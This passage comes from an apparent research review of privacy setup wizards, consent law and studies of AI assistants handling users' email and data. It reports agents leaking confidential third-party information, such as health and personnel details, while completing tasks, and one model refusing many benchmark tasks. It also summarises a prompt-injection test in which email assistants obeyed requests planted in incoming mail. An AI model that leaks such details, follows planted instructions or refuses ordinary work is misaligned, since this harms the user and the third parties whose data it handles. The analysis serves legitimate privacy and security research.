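| Wanted a more private default | 92% | 83% |
| Had never seen the setting | 80% | 58% |
| Found the setting hard to locate | 79% | 50% |

The "at least one" figures can be high even when most people accept each default. If people had a 40% chance of objecting to each of five defaults, independently, 92% of them would object to at least one. The results for single settings are more informative. When Facebook showed posts only to friends by default, 18% of its users wanted more privacy, compared with 56% of Instagram users when accounts were public by default.

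Preferences also depended on the platform. Facebook and LinkedIn both show profile details such as education and location to anyone by default. 81% of Facebook users wanted a more private default, compared with 37% of LinkedIn users. Contextual integrity would predict this difference, since people go to LinkedIn to show their work history to strangers. A wizard that asked once about "profile details" and applied the answer to every account would choose the wrong settings for many of these people.

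On Facebook, 41% of participants had never seen the setting for personalised ads, and 73% of those who looked for it found it hard to find. Design made a large difference. On Instagram, 90% of participants had trouble finding at least one setting, compared with 55% on TikTok, where the menus used clearer words. Charnsethikul and colleagues stress that people who wanted more privacy had more trouble finding the settings, but the correlation was tiny (*r* = 0.089).

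This is the best argument for wizards in the survey evidence, because a wizard brings the settings to the user. But the survey does not show how many people would then change them, since participants could ask for more privacy without giving up any feature. It also matters who writes the wizard, because a company that profits from access has an interest in how users answer its setup questions. In Cohen's article *Click Here for Confusion*, Charnsethikul describes a "tussle" between platforms that want more exposure and users who want more privacy.

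### Choices that no longer fit

A privacy choice can also stop being right after a few years. For *Moving Beyond Set-It-And-Forget-It Privacy Settings on Social Media* (2019), Mondal, Yılmaz and colleagues asked 78 Facebook users to review five randomly selected posts from their own timelines. The posts had a median age of 2.6 years. Participants saw each post's current setting and chose whether to keep it.

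About two-thirds of participants (65.3%) wanted to change at least one post, and they wanted to change 25.5% of the posts overall. They wanted a wider audience for 45 posts and a narrower one for 54, including 37 they wanted to delete. A wizard that simply became stricter over time would therefore have got almost half of these changes backwards. Participants rated 65 of the 99 changes as slightly important or not important at all.

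The study can't show how many of these settings had been wrong from the start, because nobody had recorded what the participants wanted when they posted. But some had clearly become outdated. One participant, for example, wanted to hide a trip with a former partner from a fiancée. Among people with accounts at least ten years old, the median participant also had more than four times as many friends in 2018 as in 2009, so a post shared with "friends" in 2009 had gained a much larger audience without any change to its setting. A standing rule that lets an assistant email "my contacts" would likewise cover more people as the contact list grew.

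Reviewing settings now and then may not help much. In the study by Mondal and colleagues, 45% of participants said they had used Facebook's "privacy checkup", a tool for reviewing settings. The study found no significant link between using it and wanting fewer changes, although 78 people are too few to rule one out. Asking people at setup how long a permission should last may not work well either. Mondal and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's predictions about the future visibility of their posts often didn't match what they later wanted.

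### Four questions and 14,682 decisions

Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of a setup interview for model review in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* They studied whether a language model could decide on phone permission requests for someone, given a little information about that person's preferences. They recruited people in the United States and Britain and kept 307 complete responses after quality checks.

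Participants imagined setting up an automated permission assistant and answered four questions about how comfortable they were sharing personal information, how they traded privacy against convenience, which kinds of information they found sensitive, and what made them trust others. The researchers avoided loaded words such as "privacy". They randomly assigned people to a written form or a chatbot that could ask follow-up questions, and to general questions or questions about phones. Participants spent a median of 8.3 minutes answering, and each person's answers became a "privacy statement" used as input to the model.

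Next, each participant decided on up to 52 permission requests from well-known apps. For 36 of them, the participant saw only the app and the permission, such as Spotify and location. The other 16 came with a scenario. Some requests were essential to what the user was doing, such as WhatsApp asking for the camera when the user starts a video call. Others were clearly unneeded, such as Instagram asking for the camera when the user likes a post. The rest depended on personal preference. The researchers collected 14,682 decisions, excluding answers such as "not sure".

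They then compared these decisions with those of two models, each with and without the privacy statement:

| Outcome | GPT-4o, no statement | GPT-4o, with statement | Mistral Medium 3, no statement | Mistral Medium 3, with statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user | 66.5% | 70.4% | 67.4% | 69.9% |
| Allowed what she refused | 16.4% | 10.4% | 10.1% | 6.4% |
| Refused what she allowed | 17.2% | 19.2% | 22.5% | 23.7% |

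Participants refused about 56% of all requests, so a program that refused every request would have matched their decisions that often. The models did better than that without knowing anything about the user. Adding the statement raised GPT-4o's agreement by about four percentage points, so eight minutes of questions produced about two more matching decisions out of the average participant's 48. The statement had a greater effect on the kind of error the model made, since it allowed fewer requests that the user had refused.

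Results varied widely between people. When GPT-4o was given a participant's privacy statement, its agreement with that participant's decisions ranged from 22% to 100%. The largest individual gain from adding the statement was 55 points, and the largest loss was 33. The researchers read the statements of the ten people with the largest gains and the ten with the largest losses. The biggest gains came from people with strong views who acted on them, such as one who granted every permission an app requested. Among those with losses, some had given balanced statements and made mixed decisions. Others had made equally strong statements and then contradicted them, by granting either more or less access than they had implied. These contradictions are an example of the privacy paradox within a single half-hour session, and the model did worse for these people because it relied on their statements.

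Using a chatbot instead of a form had no significant overall effect on agreement (*p* = 0.47), and neither did the focus of the questions (*p* = 0.79), although one interaction between the two was small but significant. As with the meta-analyses, a non-significant result doesn't prove that the formats are equally good, but it gives designers no reason to expect follow-up questions alone to fix a weak interview. Longer statements helped only slightly (*r* = 0.18).

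Groschupp and colleagues also checked the decisions against real phones. Of 472 permissions that Android users had granted on their own phones, participants allowed 77% in the study, compared with about 40% of all requests without a scenario, so their study decisions do reflect their real behaviour to some extent. The check can't show whether people who refused something in the study would also refuse it on their phones, because Android does not distinguish a permission that the user refused from one that an app never requested.

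The researchers tested six models without the statement: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Mistral Medium 3, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The models matched the majority's decision on 75% to 86% of the requests. All six are now old, and current models would probably reason better about what an app needs. But even a better model can't know a preference that the user never stated, or tell which half of a contradiction she meant. The study assumed that apps would not try to manipulate the model, so its results don't cover prompt injection, which an assistant reading email has to withstand.

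### Copying a person's choices or correcting them

Participants refused only 55% of the clearly unneeded requests. The researchers suggest that people trusted the apps because they were reputable. A model that copied these users perfectly would grant the other 45% of the unneeded requests.

With the statement, GPT-4o made the decision the researchers expected on 87% of the unneeded requests, but it agreed with the user on only 55% of them. This is good protection if judged by the researchers' expectations, but poor personalisation if judged by the user's choices. An assistant designed to match people's choices will copy any mistakes they make, but correcting those mistakes would replace people's judgement with the model's. It isn't always clear whether a choice is a mistake, because the researchers decided which requests were unneeded, and someone who shares her location with a music app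 may not mind doing so.

Groschupp and colleagues tried to settle such disagreements by asking the users. They showed participants some of GPT-4o's decisions with its reasons, including 611 where the participant and the model had disagreed about whether to allow a request. After seeing the reasons, participants agreed with the model in 49% of these cases, disagreed in 42%, and were unsure about the rest. They agreed with it in 60% of the cases where they had first allowed the request, but in only 27% of those where they had refused.

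These reversals could mean that the model's arguments contained something people had missed, or just that the arguments were persuasive, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which. The asymmetry suggests that people were not simply deferring to the model, since they resisted when it was more permissive than they were. But people also find it easier to defend caution than carelessness to a researcher. Showing some participants arguments for deliberately wrong decisions would have helped separate these explanations, much as Minkus and Memon learned from showing people advice that ignored their answers.

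This ambiguity affects the study's most impressive result, a success rate of 79% to 99%. The researchers counted cases where the user and the model originally agreed, plus disagreements in which the user later accepted the model's view or the model matched the expected answer. For requests without a scenario, agreement was 71%, and participants sided with the model in 55% of the disagreements they reviewed, so the success rate was 71 + 0.55 × 29, or about 87%. This method counts every user whom the model merely persuaded as a success.

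A model can also leave the doubtful cases to the user. In one configuration, GPT-4o allowed a request only when it was completely confident, but needed much less confidence to refuse. It decided 64% of the cases and never allowed anything the user had refused. However, 30% of its decisions refused something she had allowed, and the remaining 36% of cases went back to her as prompts. Her answers to those prompts may also differ from her setup answers. In Yan's experiment, some people approved actions they had told the wizard never to allow.

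## Why a setup form cannot list what an assistant will do

Even someone with firm and consistent preferences can't give instructions for situations that neither she nor the designer has thought of. Earlier wizards avoided this problem because each setting governed a fixed list, but nobody could write such a list for an assistant handling the wedding trip.

### How permitted actions go wrong

The assistant finds out what data it needs only as it works. To arrange the trip, it searches for the invitation and learns that the recommended hotel is full. It then looks for other places where guests are staying and opens a thread between her cousins. The airline then requires her passport's expiry date, which is in an old email to her employer's visa office, just below a letter about her salary. No form could have asked about that email, because the need for it arose halfway through the task. *PrivacyFlow*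 (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 12.6 tool calls per task for one agent that handled mail, calendars and notes. A form completed before the first call can either allow access to the whole mailbox or block searches that the task turns out to need.

A permission also specifies a tool, while the risk usually lies in the tool's arguments, the details that the assistant fills in for each call. Replying to the bride and forwarding a bank statement to a stranger both use the same sending tool, with different addresses and text. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, argue that whether deleting an email is appropriate depends on what it contains, whether the user wants to erase sensitive messages or clear out junk, and whether the account is for work or personal use. They think that fixed policies and confirmation prompts worked tolerably for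 phone apps because those programs could do only a few things in a few settings. A longer form could cover arguments too, but ten kinds of message and ten kinds of recipient already make a hundred combinations. Some prototypes check the arguments during use instead.

Two harmless permissions can be dangerous together. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, includes a "Rule of 2" that security researchers developed. Under the rule, an agent may do at most two of three things: process text from unknown senders, access sensitive information, and act without supervision. The guidance illustrates the combination of all three with an agent that answers email automatically, which is what the wedding guest has set up. Her "allow" for reading exposes the agent to strangers' text and gives it access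 to her private mail, and her "allow" for sending removes the supervision. A better wizard could fix this by detecting the combination and changing sending to "ask", but she would then have to approve every reply, including "yes, I'll be there".

Anyone who knows a user's email address can put a request in front of her assistant. Hostile requests of this kind are called prompt injection, but assistants can also mishandle ordinary mail. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested an email assistant built on an older model, LLaMA-3.3-70B. When the user had asked only for a summary of her mail and one email requested a reply, the assistant sent one in 49.8% of cases, rising to 54.0% when the email claimed that the assistant already had authorisation. A version of the model trained specifically to resist prompt injection did worse, replying in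 85.1% and 88.2% of cases respectively.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed rule can solve this. Forbidding an action will block some genuine requests, while allowing it will let through any request with a convincing enough story. If the bride writes from a new address and asks for the guest's travel details, the assistant should answer only if the email is genuine, and often nothing in the message reveals whether it is. The argument applies only while the assistant lacks other evidence, such as confirmation from a phone call to the bride, but the person filling in the form lacks that evidence too.

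Finally, several harmless details can together reveal a secret. Suppose the organiser asks guests about their diets and travel dates. Using the inbox, the assistant answers that its user won't be drinking, avoids soft cheese and has to fly home before the airline starts asking for a doctor's letter. The organiser can now guess that she is pregnant. Staab and colleagues describe a similar case from their tests, in which an agenda mentioned procedural "deviations" and "remediation actions" and so revealed a confidential audit to the manager under review. A setup question about "private information" can't prevent this, because what a detail reveals depends on what the recipient already knows.

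### One email and two recipients

The five parameters of contextual integrity are the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the information type and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information moves).

Suppose the wedding guest's brother emails her that he has had an operation and can't manage stairs. He asks her to book him a step-free room and not to tell the family yet. While arranging the trip, the assistant could mention his need for a step-free room to the hotel or in the guests' group thread.

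| Parameter | Email to the hotel | Email to the group thread |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The user, through her assistant | The user, through her assistant |
| Recipient | The booking desk | The guests, including the family |
| Subject | Her brother | Her brother |
| Information type | He needs a step-free room | He needs a step-free room |
| Transmission principle | He asked her to book it | He asked her not to tell the family |

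The first email does what he asked and the second breaks his trust, although the sender, subject and information are the same. The type of information also matters. Telling the hotel about the operation would share more than the booking requires.

This is why the "may read email" setting has no single right answer. The assistant has to read the brother's message to write either email. If she chooses "never", he doesn't get his room. If she chooses "allow", whether his secret is kept depends on what the assistant writes afterwards.

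Her brother also never saw the wizard. Fang and LeFevre's users decided who could see their own birthdays and addresses, but an inbox is full of information about other people, most of whom don't know that an assistant is reading it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that an agent working through a colleague's email may expose a third person's data. Even if the user's settings record her own preferences perfectly, they don't record other people's. Her brother stated his conditions in the email, where a careful assistant could find them. Most people don't, because they expect a friend to know what is confidential.

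### What agents share once they have access

If the form can't supply these norms, the assistant has to work them out itself. Two tests from 2026 measured how well agents do this when nobody is attacking them.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 everyday requests in an imitation workspace with six apps, including a messenger, a calendar and a to-do list. Each request had a recipient, items the agent had to share and items it had to leave out. On average, the agents leaked at least one forbidden item in 67.9% of scenarios and shared everything required in 68.8%. Twelve of the 15 leaked in more than half of the scenarios.

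These rates would be too high for ordinary use. The researchers built the test by searching for scenarios in which other agents completed the task and leaked, and they recommend using the results only to compare agents. The differences between agents are very large. An agent can also avoid leaks by refusing to work, so Goel and Gurevych corrected for refusals:

leakage on attempted tasks = *L* / (1 − *R*)

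Here *L* is the share of all scenarios with a leak and *R* is the share that the agent refused. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8% of scenarios, but it refused 41.9%, so its corrected rate was 32.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely refused and had a corrected rate of 14.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of including the required items, at 96.6%, but also the highest leakage rate, at 98.3%.

In that part of the study, the agents read the contents of the apps as text and wrote one final message or calendar entry. The researchers also had two Claude models operate the apps themselves in 50 scenarios. Many runs ended before the agent produced anything. In the rest, Opus 4.7 leaked in 6 of 14 runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 10. In one run, Sonnet put confidential personnel information about three employees into a status update for a colleague. These samples are very small, but they suggest that the problem also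 occurs when agents work through real screens.

The scoring depends on what the researchers consider appropriate, which is sometimes debatable. In one case, Nora wanted a status update, and the user, who was going out, asked Opus 4.7 to send her a quick message with what remained on the to-do list. It sent all 12 items, four of which counted as leaks, including the plumber, the vet and the dry-cleaner. A human assistant would probably have left out the vet, but the agent did follow the literal request.

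The second test, PrivacyBench by Staab and colleagues, is closer to an assistant's normal work. It contains 5,873 tasks in 986 sequences, and new emails, appointments and notes arrive between tasks. Each sensitive fact has a hidden list of the people who may know it. Nothing in the mailbox is labeled "confidential" or anything similar, so the agent has to infer from the situation who should learn what. The researchers designed every task so that an agent could complete it without a leak.

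| Model | Tasks with a leak | Sequences with at least one leak | Average completion score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.5% | 47.1% | 0.970 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.8% | 48.4% | 0.846 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.6% | 62.2% | 0.964 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.6% | 61.7% | 0.922 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30.5% | 85.4% | 0.902 |
| Kimi K2 | 31.9% | 87.0% | 0.892 |

A small chance of leaking on each task adds up over a sequence. Gemini 3.8 Flash avoided leaking in 89.5% of the tasks it completed or attempted. If leaks were independent, it would get through six tasks in a row without one about 51% of the time (0.895⁶), and the observed figure for whole sequences was 53%. An assistant that handled six such tasks a day would leak something about every other day. A typical day should be less risky, because the researchers deliberately placed sensitive facts near the material the agent needed.

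Between 85.6% and 92.3% of the leaks, depending on the model, happened in tasks that the agent completed. Staab and colleagues found the same pattern in a pilot study with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, where 67 of 87 privacy failures came in completed tasks. In one of these tasks, the agent had to share a volunteer's details with a food bank coordinator and included the volunteer's history of addiction recovery. The agents completed most tasks, so most leaks would fall in completed tasks even if success had no effect on leaking. But a completed task gives the user no warning of a leak, because she has no reason to check what else was in an email that went out as she asked.

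A wizard's sending rule would have applied to nearly all of these leaks, because the agents used the email-sending tool in 93% to 96% of the tasks where they leaked. Setting the rule to "never" would have prevented most leaks, but it would also have prevented much of the agents' work. Setting it to "ask" would have shown the user each email before it was sent, but she would have had to notice a single inappropriate sentence in a message that otherwise did what she wanted. Neither test gave the agents a user's answers from a setup form, so the tests can't show how much such answers would help.

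General instructions to protect privacy are unreliable. When Staab and colleagues told three of the agents to preserve the user's privacy, the share of tasks without a leak changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and it fell for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Goel and Gurevych had much more success with specific instructions. One required the agent to name the recipient, and the norms that apply to that recipient, before it wrote anything. Across three agents, this reduced leakage on attempted tasks from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the agents also included the required items more often. The two tests differ in too many ways to be sure why their results differed, but the instruction that worked made the agent consider a particular recipient. A standing preference like "be careful with my private information" is much closer to the general instruction that failed.

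Both tests have the usual limits of artificial data. Language models wrote the PrivacyBench scenarios, and a model from the same family judged the results. Several of the agents now have stronger successors, which may be more careful. Gemini 3.1 Pro gives reason for doubt, because it was very good at the tasks but leaked almost every time.

### What the law requires of consent

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues official guidance on the regulation, explains these words in detail. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), informed consent requires the person to know at least:

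- who is responsible for the processing
- the purpose of each operation
- what type of data it involves
- that she can withdraw her consent
- where relevant, that the company will use the data for automated decisions or send it to countries without adequate protection

The guidelines also describe a company that tests its consent text on panels of customers until they understand it, which would be a good way to test a setup wizard.

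Specific consent means consent to a particular purpose, so a company with several purposes has to offer a separate choice for each. A vague purpose such as "improving users' experience" is usually not specific enough. The EDPB wants to prevent function creep, in which a company gradually does more with data than people first agreed to. A television network that collects viewing habits to recommend films, for example, needs new consent before it lets other companies use them for advertising. But one consent can cover many operations that serve the same purpose.

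So the law doesn't require a list of everything the assistant will do. "Arrange my trip to the wedding" is a fairly specific purpose, and it can cover a search of the visa thread even if nobody foresaw that search. "Read and send my email" describes operations but gives no purpose. The four categories in Yan's form (spend, send, delete and read) have the same weakness, since people do each of these for many reasons. A wizard that asked about jobs, such as answering invitations or booking travel, would fit the legal standard better. An open-ended grant to act in someone's accounts probably can't meet it, because the purposes will come from requests the user hasn't made yet. Users state the purpose when they make a request, so specific consent is easier to obtain then than at setup.

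Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, warns that organisations using agentic AI may define purposes too broadly so that agents can take on open-ended tasks, and that agents may process more personal information than their instructions require. Minssen argues in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* that agents with open-ended goals challenge the law's basic assumptions about consent and purpose limitation.

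A company may not need consent, which is only one of six legal grounds for processing personal data. The provider of an assistant could argue instead that it has to read the mailbox to deliver the service the user signed up for. If that argument held, the processing would be lawful, but the user would be no better informed. The EDPB also says that even valid consent can't justify collecting data that the stated purpose doesn't need.

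Consent also covers only data about the person who gives it. The wedding guest can't consent for her brother, and his operation is health data, which the law protects more strictly. She is probably not breaking the law herself, because the European Union's data protection regulation exempts purely personal or household activities. That exemption doesn't extend to companies that provide the tools for those activities, so the assistant's provider needs a legal ground other than her consent to process her brother's data.

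EU data protection rules may change. In October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on simplifying them, and negotiations with the European Parliament come next. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises several of the largest technology companies for the whole EU. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), dated 4 December, reports that the regulator had been in contact with a number of these companies about AI agents in the preceding weeks.

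### The comparison with a human assistant

People have long delegated work without listing each action. Someone who hires a personal assistant might say "deal with my post" when neither of them knows what will arrive. The assistant will open letters from relatives, the bank and perhaps a doctor, none of whom agreed to it. Most of us would still say the employer gave informed permission, because she understood what kind of job she was handing over. If permission required her to foresee each action, nobody could hire a secretary. On this view, broad permission for an AI assistant is good enough as long as the user can undo its mistakes, some actions are firmly prohibited, and someone is accountable for any harm.

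This argument has some legal support. In guidance that covers organisations but not domestic use, the AEPD considers a case in which an AI agent replaces the employee who arranges an organisation's travel. If the agent uses the same services as the employee did, the AEPD treats the data processing as unchanged, and the organisation needs no new legal ground for it.

But an employer can give a human assistant brief instructions because she relies on the assistant's judgement. A good secretary knows without being told not to mention the brother's operation in the group thread, and asks when in doubt. The agents in the two tests often lacked this judgement. Human assistants are sometimes indiscreet too, and a fair comparison would require testing people on the same tasks. Still, an employer can interview a secretary, check references and hand over more work as trust grows, whereas someone who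 sets up an AI assistant often gives it access to the whole mailbox on the first day.

Much of the work in the wedding guest's inbox meets the condition that mistakes can be undone. If the assistant applies the wrong label, archives the wrong newsletter or writes a bad draft, she can fix it in seconds, so broad permission for such work seems reasonable even though she can't foresee each action. She may also be able to cancel a refundable booking. But once the family learns about the operation, she can't undo the disclosure. The leaks in both tests were disclosures to other people, which are the least reversible mistakes an email assistant can make.

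Firm prohibitions work when she never wants the action and the system can recognise it. For example, she can rule out permanent deletion by withholding the Gmail scope that allows it. Hennis (2026), in *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques*, reports that the AEPD now gives users similar advice. But the email to the hotel and the email to the group thread need the same permission, so a ban on sending would stop both. A ban on "sending anything confidential" relies on the same judgement that failed in the tests.

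Accountability is the hardest of the three conditions to meet. A secretary who gossips can lose her job, but an AI assistant has nothing comparable to lose, so a person or company has to answer for what it does. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop where 30 experts found that responsibility is often spread too widely for that to happen. One company may supply the model, another the application and a third the tools. Existing laws assign duties to such companies by role, but those roles don't match how an agent's work passes between them.

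Jenkins and colleagues also say that for human oversight to be effective, the person in charge needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand what is happening, the authority to act, and procedures for putting things right. The wedding guest has the authority, and she can disconnect the assistant at any time. But she lacks the information if she sees only that the hotel is booked and the guests have their answers. A log of every message would help only if she read it, and by then the messages would already have been sent. Her brother is even less able to hold anyone to account, since he may never find out that an assistant wrote the email.

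## Scenario studies of data sharing with AI assistants

A setup form can't list everything an assistant will do, but a program might predict a person's answer to a new request from their earlier answers. Fang and LeFevre's wizard did this for sharing information with Facebook friends. To find out whether it works for AI assistants, researchers have shown people imaginary requests for data and recorded what they would allow.

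### Training an assistant in the year 2049

Wu and colleagues asked 203 adults in the United States to imagine living in 2049 and training a personal assistant called MIRA. Each participant saw 20 requests from eight areas of life, including travel, health and finance. For each one, the study's website listed the data that MIRA or an app requested, usually several items. Participants could set a standing rule for each item ("always share" or "never share") or give a yes or no that applied only once, which kept the runtime prompt because MIRA would ask again.

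In one request, the user wants a plan for a weekend in San Francisco that includes surfing. A weather app asks for the dates and location. A local search tool asks for the same details and the planned activities, but also for the content of the user's email. The researchers had decided beforehand which data each tool needed. Five of the 20 requests included data that the task didn't need, and participants saw a warning that this could happen.

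An appropriate choice meant sharing an item if the task needed it and withholding it otherwise. No participant chose appropriately for every item, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of them. Nearly all (97%) shared at least one item the task didn't need, and 91% withheld at least one that it did.

Over-permissioning was the more common mistake. According to Wu and colleagues, 90% of participants over-permissioned at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. The 15.4% must be a share of the unneeded items only, because otherwise no more than 10% of participants could have been right about 90% of all items.

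Some of the refusals look deliberate. Participants withheld a child's name 65% of the time and a social security number 46% of the time, even though the researchers counted both as needed. By contrast, they shared the name of their workspace in 89% of cases where it wasn't needed, probably because they didn't know what it was for.

The researchers also asked participants which data they thought a task needed. The table shows how often people shared an item, whether always or just once:

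| | Participant thought the task needed it | Participant thought it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Task needed the data | 88.9% | 67.1% |
| Task did not need the data | 78.4% | 37.6% |

When people wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time, and 30% of the time they chose to always share it. A wizard that explained what data each tool needs could presumably prevent some of this sharing. But people also shared 38% of the items that they had correctly identified as unnecessary, so explanations alone wouldn't be enough.

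### Entertainment, finance and passport scans

Participants chose "always share" for 55.6% of items in entertainment but only 22.2% in finance. "Never share" ranged from 2.9% to 16.9% in the same two areas. Overall, 82.8% of participants chose "always share" at least once. (The paper also gives this figure as 95.1%, but only the lower number fits its statement that 17.2% never chose it.)

More people (25.6%) never chose "always share" in the requests that contained unneeded data. Wu and colleagues suggest that the assistant's mistakes made people more cautious. This may be right, but participants also had fewer chances to choose "always share" in these requests, because there were only five of them.

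Answers also varied a good deal within each area. In travel, people chose "always share" for 44% of the items a calendar tool requested, but for only 18% of those involving cloud storage, where the assistant would fetch documents such as passport scans. A wizard that asked only one question about travel would not capture this difference.

Asking people which areas worry them may not help much either. Participants named the three areas where they cared most about privacy. Those who named travel chose "always share" for 20% of travel items, compared with 36% for all participants. But those who named finance chose it for 22% of finance items, the same as everyone else.

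### How the predictor works

Wu and colleagues used these answers to build a program that predicts whether someone would share a new item. It combines her own past decisions with those of similar people:

1. The researchers kept only the firm answers, counting "always share" as allow and "never share" as deny. They also dropped people who had given firm answers to fewer than five requests, which left 7,563 decisions by 181 people.
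2. The program looks for people who decide alike, using collaborative filtering, a technique common in recommendation systems. It gives each person and each request a list of numbers, then repeatedly averages each list with the lists of its neighbours. A person's neighbours are the requests she has decided on, and a request's neighbours are the people who decided on it.
3. To predict a decision, the program multiplies the person's list by the request's list, entry by entry, and adds up the results: score = Σ *pₖrₖ*. A score above a set threshold means allow.
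4. The program keeps only its most reliable predictions, which cover 35% of requests. When the researchers included the others, the final accuracy fell.
5. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, receives these predictions as text, along with the user's past decisions, her age, gender and education, and what she has said about AI and privacy. It answers allow or deny and states how confident it is.

To test the program, the researchers divided each person's requests into five parts and predicted each part from the other four. They also tried giving the model less of the person's history:

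| Past requests used | Agreed with the user | Allowed what she refused | Refused what she allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 31% | 34% |
| 1–4 | 78% | 25% | 21% |
| 2–8 | 82% | 21% | 16% |
| 3–12 | 84% | 19% | 15% |
| 4–16 | 85% | 15% | 15% |

The third column shows a percentage of the items the user refused, and the fourth shows a percentage of the items she allowed. Without any history, the model agreed with users 66.9% of the time. One to four past requests raised agreement by 10.8 percentage points, and the full history raised it to 85.1%.

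The 66.9% accuracy is lower than the 69.3% that a program would have achieved by sharing everything, since 5,244 of the 7,563 firm answers were "always share". But that program would have leaked every item that anyone wanted to keep private, so the two error columns matter as well as the accuracy.

### What the high-confidence figure covers

Wu and colleagues also report 94.4% accuracy when the model acts only on its high-confidence predictions, which make up 25.9% of cases. Out of 100 requests, the model would decide about 26, get one or two of them wrong, and leave 74 to the user. This would still save the user some work, but far less than readers might assume from the 94.4% figure.

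Even these numbers leave out the cases where people were undecided, because the researchers removed every answer that was some form of "ask me next time" before testing. Those made up more than half of the answers. On average, participants answered "always" for 33.8% of items and "never" for 10.7%. The undecided cases are probably the hardest to predict, and an assistant would face them often.

Accuracy here again means agreement with the user's own choice, so a program is scored as correct when it shares a workspace name with a tool that doesn't need it, if the user chose to share it too. The program also draws on other people's decisions, and they may overshare in the same way. The language model usually followed the collaborative filter's predictions even when they were wrong. Wu and colleagues also write that, outside their analysis of over-permissioning, they considered only the data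 that tasks needed. If that applies to the predictor, its accuracy doesn't show whether it would refuse an unnecessary request.

Accuracy also varied by person and by type of data. The program predicted every decision correctly for 12.7% of people, but only 49% of decisions for one person. That person was generally willing to share data about travel, health and the home, but not about shopping, finance or social life, so their choices in one group of areas were a misleading guide to the other. The program predicted decisions correctly for 92% of calendar requests, but only 76% of requests involving text messages or cloud storage. For payment details, it refused 87.5% of the requests that users had allowed.

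A wizard would have trouble identifying the people it would serve badly. The researchers found no significant difference in trust in AI, use of AI or concern about privacy between the fifth of users with the best predictions and the fifth with the worst.

### Predicting choices from a profile

If predictions work because they draw on past decisions, a wizard that asks only about a person's background and attitudes should do poorly. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested this with 1,000 people from five earlier studies, including 200 from the MIRA study. Nine language models were given up to three kinds of information about each person: demographics, experience with AI, and stated attitudes to privacy. The models then answered the same questions about sharing data that the person had answered, 9,400 in all.

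The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched people's answers 40.4% of the time, and 36.3% of the time without any information about the person. These scores are much lower than the MIRA predictor's, partly because the test was harder. A model usually had to pick the exact answer out of four or five options, so "somewhat agree" counted as wrong if the person had said "agree".

A better comparison is with a program that gives everyone the most common answer to each question. It was right 48.8% of the time across the five studies. On the MIRA questions it scored 54.0%, compared with 42.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the program had seen the answers of the people in the test and the language model hadn't. Still, the result suggests that knowing what most people choose is more useful than knowing someone's general attitudes.

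Larger models and longer reasoning made almost no difference. The models did worst with people who had a lot of experience with AI. Flemings and Annavaram suspect the models treated experience as a sign of willingness to share. If so, a setup question such as "How often do you use AI?" could make a wizard too permissive for the people most likely to connect an assistant to their accounts.

*Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) compares how well people's privacy attitudes and their earlier decisions predict their other decisions. One of its datasets came from a British survey of 1,737 people about which data a smart home assistant could acceptably share, and with whom. A language model summarised some of each person's answers in a short text, and another model used the summary to predict the rest. Predictions were 87% accurate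 when the summary was based on earlier sharing decisions and 67% accurate when it was based on general privacy attitudes. In a survey about biometric data, the figures were 63% and 50%.

Groschupp and colleagues found a small benefit from written privacy statements. The best setup questions seem to be about small decisions, for example, "May your assistant give your travel dates to a hotel?"

Attitudes may stay predictive for longer, though. When Fawaz and colleagues used answers from a 2014 survey to predict the overall pattern of behaviour in 2023, attitudes worked better than past behaviour. The researchers suggest basing the summary on attitudes at first and regularly updating it with recent decisions. The summaries are also short enough for a user to read and correct, which would be an advantage over a hidden score. The experiments measured only how well the summaries predicted answers,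 not whether people would notice mistakes in their own.

### Messages that people would partly accept

In the MIRA study, people either shared an item or didn't. An assistant that writes messages also has to decide how much to say. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, with 169 American adults and 60 situations in which sharing would usually break a privacy norm. In one situation, someone tells a mutual friend about the new daily routine of a woman who survived partner violence.

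For each situation, a language model wrote nine versions of the message. In one situation, the vaguest version says that an unnamed friend is settling into a healthier routine, while the most detailed names her as Emily and mentions the park where she jogs and the support group she attends. Participants said which versions they would be comfortable with as the sender, the recipient or the person the message was about. For some participants, a person sent the message, and for others, the sender's AI assistant did.

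In 72% of cases, participants accepted some versions and refused others. They accepted all nine versions in 15% of cases and none in 13%. A setting that either allows or forbids sharing would therefore have matched all their answers in only 28% of cases.

People's answers also depended heavily on the situation. On average, a person's judgements differed between two situations for 36% of the versions. Two people judging the same situation from the same position differed for 41%, compared with about 50% if both had tossed a coin. The researchers chose situations where sharing was risky, so people would probably agree more about ordinary messages.

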